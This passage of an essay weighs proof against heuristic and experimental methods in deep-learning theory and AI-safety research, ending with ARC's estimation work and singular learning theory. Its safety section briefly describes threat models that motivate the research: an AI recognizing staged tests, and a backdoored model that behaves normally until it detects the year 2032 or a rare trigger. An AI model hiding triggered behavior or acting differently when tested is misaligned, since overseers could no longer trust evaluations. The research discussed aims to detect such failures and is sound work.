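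The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case, because its statement is short and uses definitions that many experts had examined. A theorem about learning has to define the network, the data, the training method and the order of the limits, often without an established library to draw on. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick bound of August 2026 comes with a file that connects its formal statements to the paper's notation, which makes the two easier to compare, but someone still has to compare them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release came with complete Lean certificates. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

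### Cheaper certificates and scarce explanations

All this weakens the objection that proofs cost too much. According to OpenAI, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, some of them partial. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result took the equivalent of about 32 hours of use and cost between $1,100 and $11,000. This excludes the cost of developing the model, but it is still far less than paying a mathematician for several years.

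If AI makes proofs easier to attempt, it could also reduce the selection problem in the record of confirmed formulas. If someone gave an AI system a long list of replica formulas and published the refutations and failed attempts along with the proofs, people could start to estimate how often such formulas are wrong. That estimate would still leave out formulas that were too hard to prove or refute.

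Explaining proofs still takes a lot of work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after OpenAI's release that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs so far. He quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on one of the problems and found much of the new proof unclear. Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can write readable accounts of them. He also warns that AI exposition can be too smooth, because it makes the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so readers cannot tell where to slow down.

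Mathematicians probably lose less when the proof of a replica formula is unreadable than when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. Physicists usually have a cavity argument that gives reasons for the formula, and a certified proof adds the certainty they lack. People can also use a certified theorem as a step in a longer argument without understanding its proof. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in OpenAI's release cite its new result on the zeros of the zeta function. But an unreadable proof of Parisi's formula in 1980 would not have taught anyone the interpolation method, and statisticians could not have adapted the proof to other models.

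*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) illustrates what reading a proof can add. It concerns algorithms that must fix part of their answer before seeing all the data. An AI model suggested a proof technique that worked only for the binary perceptron, and only for solutions with no other solution within a distance proportional to N. The researchers worked through the technique, simplified it, and, again with an AI model, extended the result to general perceptrons and to solutions isolated only within a distance that grows like a power of log N.

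## What this implies for deep-learning theory

Easier proofs would help most where the derivation is a theory's weakest part. In deep-learning theory, the model is often weaker than the derivation, because the networks that theorists can solve are much simpler than the ones engineers train. Suppose a heuristic formula differs by 1% from the true behavior of its model, and the model differs by 30% from the network it is meant to describe. Proving the right formula removes only the 1% error. People can therefore learn very little about real networks from a correct theorem about a solvable model.

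### Spin-glass theorems and the loss surface

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. The loss has many local minima, yet training a large network from different random starting points usually leads to similar errors. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain this with theorems about spin glasses.

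They considered networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Apart from a constant factor, the output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

Y = Σ x · A · w₁w₂…w_H

Here x is the input value where the path starts, A is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise, and the w's are the H weights along the path. This much is exact. To turn the sum into the energy of a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues made four assumptions:

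- Every path has its own independent Gaussian input.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input is.
- The network needs only a small set of distinct weights, which occur about equally often in all combinations.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

The first assumption is far from true. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 7.84 million paths, and each input value feeds 10,000 of them. The model replaces 784 random numbers with 7.84 million independent ones.

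Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass in which spins interact in groups of H. Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý had already proved that, in a large system, almost all local minima of that energy lie between −E₀ and −E∞ per weight, where −E₀ is the lowest energy and E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H). For H = 3, E₀ is about 1.657 and E∞ about 1.633, so a typical bad minimum is only 1.5% worse than the best one. For H = 10, the difference is about 11%. If real networks behaved this way, getting stuck in a local minimum during training would not be a concern.

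As a check, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The final losses varied less as the networks got wider, and simulated spin glasses showed the same trend. The resemblance was only qualitative, because these networks had one hidden layer, which corresponds to H = 2. In that case, the spin-glass energy is a quadratic function on a sphere, with only one local minimum apart from a change of sign, and the band has zero width.

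Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked in *Open Problem* whether anyone could drop some of them.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the simplified loss no longer contains the correct labels, so its landscape is the same whether the network is learning to recognize digits or memorizing random labels. Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions but still let paths switch on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights, and proved that every local minimum is then a global one. But averaging over the random switching makes the network linear in its inputs. Such a network cannot compute whether two inputs of ±1 have the same sign, which four ReLU units can do exactly.

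Other researchers looked for bad minima directly. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed a set of ten data points on which a network with two hidden units has a local minimum that gets only four right, although other weights get eight right. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves that bad minima exist under much weaker assumptions. Neither result refutes the spin-glass picture, which allows bad minima in small networks and rare ones in large networks.

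*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) is harder to reconcile with it. When the teacher and student networks had the same number of hidden units, up to 20, gradient descent often got stuck in bad minima, and the chance of this seemed to approach 1 as the networks grew. Giving the student one extra unit made bad minima much rarer, and with two or more extra units, none appeared in the experiments. The outcome depended on whether the student had more units than the task required, which a model without labels cannot represent.

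In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues tested the assumption about active paths. If it held, every unit would be active on about the same fraction of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and an activation probability of one half, these fractions should vary by only about half a percentage point. They varied far more in trained networks, though some untrained networks came closer to the assumption. Baskerville and colleagues also extended the theory from ReLU to general activation functions and found the same number of minima to leading order. The original result is therefore not specific to ReLU, but the theory also leaves out the effect of the choice of activation function, which can strongly affect training.

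The problems these critics identified all came from the gap between the spin-glass model and real neural networks. None of them found a mistake in the spin-glass theorems, and a more rigorous treatment of the spin glass would not have narrowed that gap.

### Learning mechanics

One response is to put less effort into theorems and more into comparing theory with real networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proposed such a program in April, called "learning mechanics". They want a mathematical theory that describes how training proceeds using a few overall statistics. They prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous worst-case bounds, because such bounds must also cover data that nobody will ever encounter. They advise newcomers to run experiments often and consider a useful way of thinking about a type of problem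 "generally more valuable than a difficult theorem".

The edge of stability is one example. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, the weights oscillate across the valley in steps that grow without limit. In experiments published in 2021, the largest curvature of the loss rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there, while the loss kept falling. Theorists later explained that it stays there because the oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions. They have also proved that the initial rise occurs in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation of the rise in realistic networks.

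Others have made similar proposals. In the Microsoft Research talk *Physics of AI*, Bubeck recommends combining controlled experiments with toy models and reasoning that is not fully rigorous. Liu (2026) argues in *What's the difference* that rigor in mathematics "often comes at the cost of faithfulness to reality".

Skeptics object that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena after experimenters found them, and that engineers use little of it. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds few theories of deep learning that extrapolate reliably to very different conditions. His two exceptions are infinite-width theories that predict how to set learning rates, and scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models, data and computing power grow. Simon and colleagues count both as successes but concede that nobody can yet predict the exponents of scaling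 laws from first principles in realistic settings.

Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. The spin-glass theory partly supports this objection, since its worst omission was the labels, which are part of the data.

The program also depends on an unproved assumption, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks are noisy approximations of infinitely large ones, and that the error from their finite size is small enough to manage. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has made the hypothesis precise either, but that little analytical work on large models makes sense without it.

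### Choosing learning rates for wide networks

The best evidence that the program is useful is a rule for setting the learning rate. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, and searching for it on the largest model takes a lot of compute. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, lets engineers find a good value on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

A short calculation shows why wider networks need smaller learning rates in their hidden layers when trained with Adam. A hidden unit adds up n products of a weight and an activation, where n is the width. The weights start with random signs, so the products partly cancel, and weights of size 1/√n keep the sum moderate. The changes from training add up instead, because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η in the direction that reduces the loss. For a given input, all n changes push the sum the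 same way, so one step shifts it by about η · n times the average size of an activation. With η = 0.001 and activations of size 1, the shift is 0.25 at a width of 250 and 8 at a width of 8,000. To keep the shift constant, engineers have to divide the hidden layers' learning rate by 32 when they make the network 32 times as wide.

μP also makes the initial output weights smaller, of size 1/n instead of 1/√n. The hidden units then have to change noticeably before the output can, so the network learns new features instead of just recombining its random initial ones.

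This calculation needs no theorem, but it covers only one step. After several steps the weights depend on earlier activations, which depend on earlier weights, and these dependencies could upset the scaling. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs theorems, which also settled when a matrix and its transpose can be treated as independent, track such dependencies in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Edward Hu used them to classify the possible scaling rules. Every rule under which training neither blows up nor stalls leads either to a limit where the features stay frozen, as in the neural tangent kernel, or to one where they evolve, as in μP. Experiments could have compared particular rules but could not have excluded a third type of limit.

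In tests on transformers, the architecture behind language models, the best learning rate stayed almost constant across widths under μP and drifted downward under the standard rule. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of μP "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". The theorems let the width go to infinity while the data stay fixed, but the widths of real models are much smaller than their data sets. The existence of a limit also doesn't show how wide a network must be to get close to it. If the best learning rate at width n differs from its limiting value by a fraction 10/n, the difference is about 4% at a width of 256, but if the fraction is 10/√n, the difference is more than 60%. Both differences shrink to zero as the width grows, but a narrow network would be a good guide to the best learning rate for a wide one only in the first case. Later work suggests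 that a few statistics of the network stabilize at small widths and largely determine the best learning rate.

For μP the modelling gap is fairly small, because the theorems apply to realistic architectures and do not require Gaussian data. The finite-size gap remains, and the evidence that it is small has so far come more from experiments than from theorems. Skeptics of rigor can fairly say that the short calculation and these experiments would have been enough to justify using the rule. But Yang and Hu arrived at the rule through the theorems.

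### Double descent

Physicists calculated another well-known phenomenon, double descent, long before most machine-learning researchers noticed it. Test error often peaks when a model has just enough parameters to fit the data exactly, then falls again as the model grows, although classical statistics suggests that a model with too many parameters for its data will fit the noise and predict badly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern in 2019. Manfred Opper and colleagues had found a peak of the same kind in 1990, when they calculated how well a perceptron generalizes under a simple linear learning rule.

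Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Let a teacher with N weights of total squared size 1 label P random Gaussian inputs, with noise of variance σ² added to the labels. The student takes the smallest weights that fit the data as well as possible. With α = P/N, its squared error on new inputs, not counting the noise in their labels, is in the high-dimensional limit

1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1.

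With 100 weights and σ² = 0.25, the error is 0.75 after 50 examples, 2.35 after 90, 2.5 after 110 and 0.25 after 200. Near α = 1, the student has almost no freedom in how it fits the examples, so it needs large weights to reproduce their noise. When α is well below 1, many sets of weights fit the examples, and the one with the smallest norm adds less error.

Trevor Hastie, Andrea Montanari and colleagues later proved formulas like these for a wide class of linear models. Their proofs made the result more general but didn't change the basic picture. The lack of a proof probably doesn't explain why other fields overlooked the peak for so long, since anyone could have seen it in a simple simulation. For deep networks, the evidence is still mainly experimental, because the theorems cover only models that are linear in their trained weights.

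### Finding the source of a disagreement

Defenders of rigor have a strong argument that proof matters, even though these examples make it look optional. When a theory eventually disagrees with an experiment, proof helps narrow down the cause. If mathematicians have proved the formula, the derivation cannot be at fault, so once larger experiments have ruled out finite-size effects, the problem must be the model. If the formula is unproved, the problem could be either the model or the derivation.

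Suppose a researcher trains a committee machine with three hidden units on photographs with random labels and finds that it can fit at most 2.9 examples per weight, while the replica-symmetric formula gives 4.02. Most of the discrepancy comes from the formula's derivation, because the formula is wrong even for random inputs, where better calculations give 3.0 to 3.14. The strong correlations between the photographs' pixels can explain at most the small remainder, and less if the training algorithm missed solutions that exist. A researcher who trusted the formula might blame those correlations for the whole discrepancy and spend a year on a theory of correlated inputs.

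Now suppose the researcher uses a perceptron and measures a capacity of 1.5 instead of 2. Cover's formula is a theorem, and a standard algorithm always finds a solution if one exists, so neither can explain the difference. Cover's count holds even for correlated inputs, as long as any N of them are linearly independent, so the photographs must violate that condition. They would if a quarter of the pixels were black in every picture, because the weights on those pixels would have no effect and the capacity would fall to exactly 1.5.

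The same reasoning applies to the loss surface. A trained network's loss has a few very large curvatures and a great many near zero, as Baskerville and colleagues note, whereas the spin-glass model implies a smooth semicircular distribution. Critics could question the assumptions about networks without rechecking the spin-glass mathematics.

Researchers can often get the same information from a control experiment. Training the committee machine on random inputs would have shown within a day that the formula was wrong. The argument for proof is therefore strongest where such a control is impossible or too imprecise.

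### When simulation can replace a proof

A simulation can take the place of a proof if researchers can run the model under its own assumptions, at the sizes they care about, and accurately measure the quantity the formula predicts. The discrepancy between the simulation and the formula should also shrink at a steady rate as the size grows. Many replica-symmetric formulas for errors and overlaps meet these conditions. Simulation is much less reliable in three situations.

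The first is extrapolation to much larger systems. Suppose a quantity equals n^0.1. A straight line in log n fits its values for n between 10 and 1,000 to within 3%, but at n = one billion the line gives 4.2 and the true value is 7.9. Liu, who expects small models to be informative, accepts that a phenomenon may grow, shrink or turn into something else in larger ones. Scaling laws show that extrapolation can work without a proof, but they have a long record, and each new generation of models tests them again. A formula with no such record deserves less trust far outside the range where people have checked it.

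Experiments also struggle to rule out rare events. If none of 1,000 training runs ends in a bad minimum, the probability of one could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability above one in a million takes about three million runs without a bad minimum. A proof can sometimes rule out rare events easily. For a binary perceptron with 100 weights and 300 examples, the counting bound of Haussler and colleagues puts the chance that any wrong weight vector fits the data below one in three million. A direct simulation would have to search 2^100 weight vectors in each of millions of runs.

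Slow convergence can mislead people even at large sizes. If the discrepancy shrinks like 1/√N, going from a thousand weights to a million reduces it by a factor of about 32. If it shrinks like 1/log N, the same increase only halves it, and someone running simulations could easily conclude that it never vanishes. Convergence is often slow near a threshold. In the regression example with 100 weights, the exact average error after 200 examples is 0.2525, while the limit formula gives 0.25. After 110 examples, closer to the threshold, the exact error is 2.78, while the formula gives 2.5.

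A theorem about the infinite-size limit does not show how accurate its result is at a given finite size unless it comes with an error bound for that size. Only measurements on real networks can show how much the simplified model differs from them, because proofs and simulations of the model leave the real networks out.

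## What this implies for theory meant to make AI safe

For most questions about deep learning, people can fall back on measuring a real network. Safety researchers often can't, because the behavior they worry about may occur once in a billion uses, or only in systems more capable than today's. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the nonprofit Alignment Research Center gives the example of asking whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. The Center warns that running the system on huge numbers of inputs may not answer this, since the system may recognize a staged opportunity as a test.

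Conditions can also change after testing. The 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate on today's inputs is close to zero, and no number of ordinary test runs would reveal the problem. So although simulation can often replace a proof about a solvable model, it is a weaker substitute here.

### Typical behavior and the tail

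Physicists' formulas mostly describe typical behavior, while safety often depends on the tail of a distribution. A theory that describes typical behavior almost perfectly can be useless for predicting the tail. Suppose a theory predicts that a network's output follows a standard normal distribution, but an unusual trigger, present in one input in a million, makes the output 10. The trigger changes the mean by 0.00001 and the variance by about 0.0001, so almost any experiment would confirm the theory. Under the theory, the chance of an output above 6 is about one in a billion, but the true chance is a thousand times higher.

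Physicists can calculate the probabilities of some rare events. For example, in the replica method, the average of Zⁿ with n above zero gives extra weight to data sets with unusually large Z, so it carries information about atypical data. But these events involve a whole large system shifting together. A handful of units could recognize a trigger phrase without noticeably changing any of the order parameters.

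### Proofs about a model of the world

One response is to require proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a research program called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that the system meets the specification within the model, or prove a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

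Critics object that such a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world. Suppose a proof shows that harm has a probability of at most one in a million in the model. If the model's probabilities can be off by one percentage point, the proof shows only that the real probability is at most 1.0001%. Relying on the original figure would require knowing that the model's probabilities are accurate to about one in a million, for events that people have rarely or never observed. An error of one percentage point would be excellent in a theory of test error, but here it makes the guarantee about ten thousand times weaker.

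The objection is weaker when the "world" is itself a mathematical object, such as a program that must never read outside its own memory. AI that writes proofs easily should make such guarantees more common. It helps much less with claims about people's health or an economy, where the hard part is describing the system accurately in mathematics.

A model can also leave open what nobody knows. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn, uses models of this kind. Many of its intended theorems bound regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best available policy. Standard Bayesian guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is unrealistic for an agent much simpler than its environment. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability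 distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. A hypothesis might specify that every even-numbered observation is 0 and leave the odd-numbered ones open.

The guarantee then requires only a partial description of the world to be true, but a vague description usually gives a weak guarantee. A second modelling gap is that the theorems cover agents that follow the theory's rules, and a language model trained by gradient descent may not be one of them.

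### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center is looking for a form of reasoning that is weaker than proof but has clearer rules than most heuristic calculations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a formal argument π and returns an estimate G(Y | π). By default, the Center presumes that quantities are independent until an argument shows that they are correlated.

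Number theorists have long reasoned like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near x, about 1 in every log x numbers is prime. If the two numbers in a pair were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs below one million. But if the first number is odd, so is the second, which doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 reduces it to about 9,400, and doing the same for every other prime gives 8,248, compared with the actual count of 8,169.

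In this example, the point about odd numbers is true, yet adding it moved the estimate from 24% too low to 53% too high. A heuristic estimate can get worse when someone adds one correct argument and leaves out the next, whereas later information never invalidates a correct proof.

Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors:

G( Y − G(Y | π) | π ) = 0

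If an estimator can use the same arguments to predict that its answer is 3 too low, it should already have added 3. The paper explores several ways to make this principle precise. The principle requires only consistency, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong because nobody gave it the relevant argument.

The Alignment Research Center wants to apply such estimates to the probability of a catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* (2025), one of its papers, gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who understands the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating them separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

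The same example shows why an unproved assumption is riskier in the tail. Suppose one input in a billion contains something that triggers all three conditions at once. Each condition then becomes only about 0.1% more likely, too small a change to detect with three million samples. But the probability of catastrophe rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 10⁻⁹, so the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion. In a calculation of average error, a correlation this small would hardly matter.

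The Center answers that the explanation π has to include such structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for procedure. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The procedure would not require anyone to have seen a failure. The last step adds a risk that physicists don't face with a magnet, because training the model to lower the estimate could also favor dangers that the estimator misses.

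### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a standard for these estimators. Suppose someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results. According to this conjecture, some "mechanistic" estimator can match or beat that average's accuracy in about the same time, if it has a suitable explanation no longer than a constant times the length of the network's description. The Center admits it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason yet to expect the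 same output from the other inputs.

An early version of the conjecture had a loophole because the explanation could contain the answer. The current version therefore requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, though the estimator need not be able to check the explanation. In the version most relevant to practice, a second algorithm observes training and builds the explanation. The accuracy guarantee then holds on average over the randomness of training, so it again applies to typical networks.

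Matching sampling is also a weak standard for rare events. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, the typical error from a million samples is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 32 times the probability itself. Guessing zero is more accurate, so an estimator could meet the standard without distinguishing a rare catastrophe from an impossible one. The Center expects estimators that match sampling in every case to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this is a further conjecture.

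Stating conjectures precisely has already been useful. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) considered a stronger claim than the matching sampling principle, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found estimators that do this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. In December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle.

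One of the first problems the Alignment Research Center solved in this framework was estimating Z, the fraction of weight vectors that fit every example in the perceptron's storage problem. The replica calculation gives the typical value of log Z, while the Center's algorithm estimates Z for a particular random data set. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the method to related problems, such as random satisfiability.

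### Cumulant propagation in random networks

The Center's most detailed result concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with L hidden layers of n units each and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. They aim to calculate the average output for one particular set of weights when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Most theories of wide random networks average over the weights instead, which gives one answer for the whole family of networks.

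With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the calculation is exact. Each unit receives a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² equal to the sum of the squared weights, about 2. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the unit's average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.56. The network's average output is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its output weight, so we can compute it without running the network on any input.

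In deeper networks, the sums that later units receive are only approximately Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe the deviation with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order, which include skewness, are zero for a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some order K and starts from the known cumulants of the input. It then goes through the network layer by layer in two alternating steps:

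- At a weight matrix, it combines the cumulants of the incoming activations according to the weights. This step adds no error of its own.
- At an activation function, it expands the function in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables, and computes the new cumulants from the old ones with a series that it cuts off.

The means at the output are the estimate. Ignoring cumulants above order K is a version of the presumption of independence, because it assumes that groups of more than K units have no joint dependence beyond what smaller groups explain.

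For two units that receive Gaussian inputs, the covariance of their outputs is a series in increasing powers of c, the covariance of their inputs. Keeping only the first term works well for two different units but not for a unit's own variance. Suppose the units use ReLU and their inputs have variance 1. For two different units, c is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 that is 0.06, and the second term is only about 2% of the first. For a unit paired with itself, c is 1. The first term is then 0.25 while the true variance is 0.341, so the first term alone is 27% too low at any width.

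Wu and colleagues therefore treat powers of a single unit's activation separately. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. Their error analysis led them to both changes. In an experiment without them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, as expected from the analysis. Christiano and colleagues had already introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 without these details, so this is good evidence that rigorous work supplies tools.

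The theorem compares computing time at equal accuracy. Reaching a mean squared error of order ε² by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The basic version of cumulant propagation matches this. A version that stores high-order cumulants in a compressed form needs time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The conditions are:

- The depth stays fixed as the width grows.
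- The activation functions are polynomials.
- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

At width 256, sampling needs about 65,000 runs to reach an accuracy of 1/n², ignoring constants. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so it allows large errors in a small fraction of networks. It also doesn't cover ReLU, which Wu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, although they expect the proof to extend to it.

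In the main test, the networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, and the reference values came from about 17 billion samples per network. Cumulant propagation beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor reached about 1,000. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized them for hardware.

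To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a unit's input exceeds 3. They used about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need, and sampling that many times would usually miss an event with a probability much below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, about two in a million. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

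This result addresses the weakness of simulation, but the rare event is a mild one. A value above 3 lies in the tail of a distribution that is close to Gaussian, and a few cumulants describe that tail well. A hidden trigger like the one that makes the output 10 would produce a separate bump far from the rest of the distribution, so success on the tail event provides little evidence about events like the trigger.

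### What training changes

Training creates correlations that the method assumes are absent. In a simple example, 20 units each output +1 or −1. The first 19 are random and independent, and the last is the product of the others. Any 19 of the 20 are mutually independent, so every joint cumulant of fewer than 20 different units is zero. Yet the product of all 20 is always +1. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order 4 would estimate the average product as 0. Such a pattern is extremely unlikely in a random network, but training could create it if doing so lowered the loss.

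The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that random networks are only part of the "base case" of an argument by induction, and that the "inductive step", an update after each training step, is much harder. In *Competing with sampling*, it did not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer and trained output weights, because the largest cumulants might then be of high order. It proposed instead to approximate the network by a polynomial, learn the polynomial's coefficients alongside training, and calculate the cumulants from those coefficients, but it had only partly worked out the last step. Wu and colleagues trained a small network by minimizing a cumulant-based estimate of its loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable once the network was no longer random.

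Estimation gets harder with depth even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most of order (L/n)^K. In 2026 the Center and the company AIcrowd ran a contest to find better estimators. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. A contestant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, puts the advantage of third-order propagation over sampling at 46 times for 4 layers but only 1.3 times for 32.

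The organizers then changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which makes the conjectured bound 512 times smaller for K = 3. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that cumulant methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 at this size.

504aldo's own entry also relied on an unproved shortcut. Tracking fourth-order cumulants properly took too much computation, but 504aldo noticed that an important part of them was roughly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. Using this pattern nearly halved the error with no extra computation. Nobody knows why the pattern holds. That hardly matters in the contest, since anyone can compare the result with billions of samples. No such comparison would be available for a rare catastrophe in a trained network, so a similar shortcut would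 need some other justification.

### Physics methods and singular learning theory

Other researchers want to work on safety more like physicists, by building simple models, measuring a few quantities in real networks, and revising the theory when the measurements don't match it. Learning mechanics is a similar program for deep learning in general. Physicists who propose this approach for safety also warn against their own habits, such as treating too many things as Gaussian or mistaking an analogy with physics for a law.

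Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the history of steam engines to argue that AI safety needs a deeper theory. Engineers first improved the engines by trial and error. After accidents such as an 1817 boiler explosion in Norwich, which killed ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended stronger materials, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics provided the deeper explanation decades later. Hoogland thinks AI safety is at a similar stage and compares evaluations to the pressure tests. Two models can behave identically on all their training data but differently afterwards, so Hoogland wants a theory of how data shape a model's internal structure.

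Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is Hoogland's candidate. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which the data assign a probability to every setting of the weights. For a region of weights around a good solution, the theory gives a free energy of approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where n is now the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the minimum. If the loss near its minimum is w², the weights with loss below ε fill a range proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If it is w⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4.

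The formula predicts sudden changes during learning. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its λ is 4 lower. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 4 log n, at about 3,230 examples. The simpler solution is more probable below that number, and the more accurate one is more probable above it. A safety researcher might hope to detect when a model switches to a different internal algorithm by measuring λ.

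In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the theory's theorems are correct but argues that real networks are not in the regime where they apply. The theorems describe what happens when the number of weights is fixed and the number of examples goes to infinity. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to reach that regime could grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

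Vaintrob's other objection is that the special shape of the loss has to be exact. If the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w² instead of w⁴, the quadratic term dominates close enough to the minimum, and the limiting λ is 1/2 instead of 1/4. But with fewer than about a million examples, learning would still behave as if λ were close to 1/4, so the theorem gives the right limit but predicts poorly for practical amounts of data. In this one-weight example, approximating the loss as w⁴ still gives a useful answer over a wide range of dataset sizes. Vaintrob doubts that such an approximation works in large networks, where small and large effects are not cleanly separated.

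One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a large weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) are clearly nonzero and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks, most singular values fall off roughly like i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. For α = 0.4, the hundredth value is 0.158 times the first, and the next is only 0.4% smaller, so there is no natural cutoff. Vaintrob reports that the theory then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but leaves out much of the mathematics behind this.

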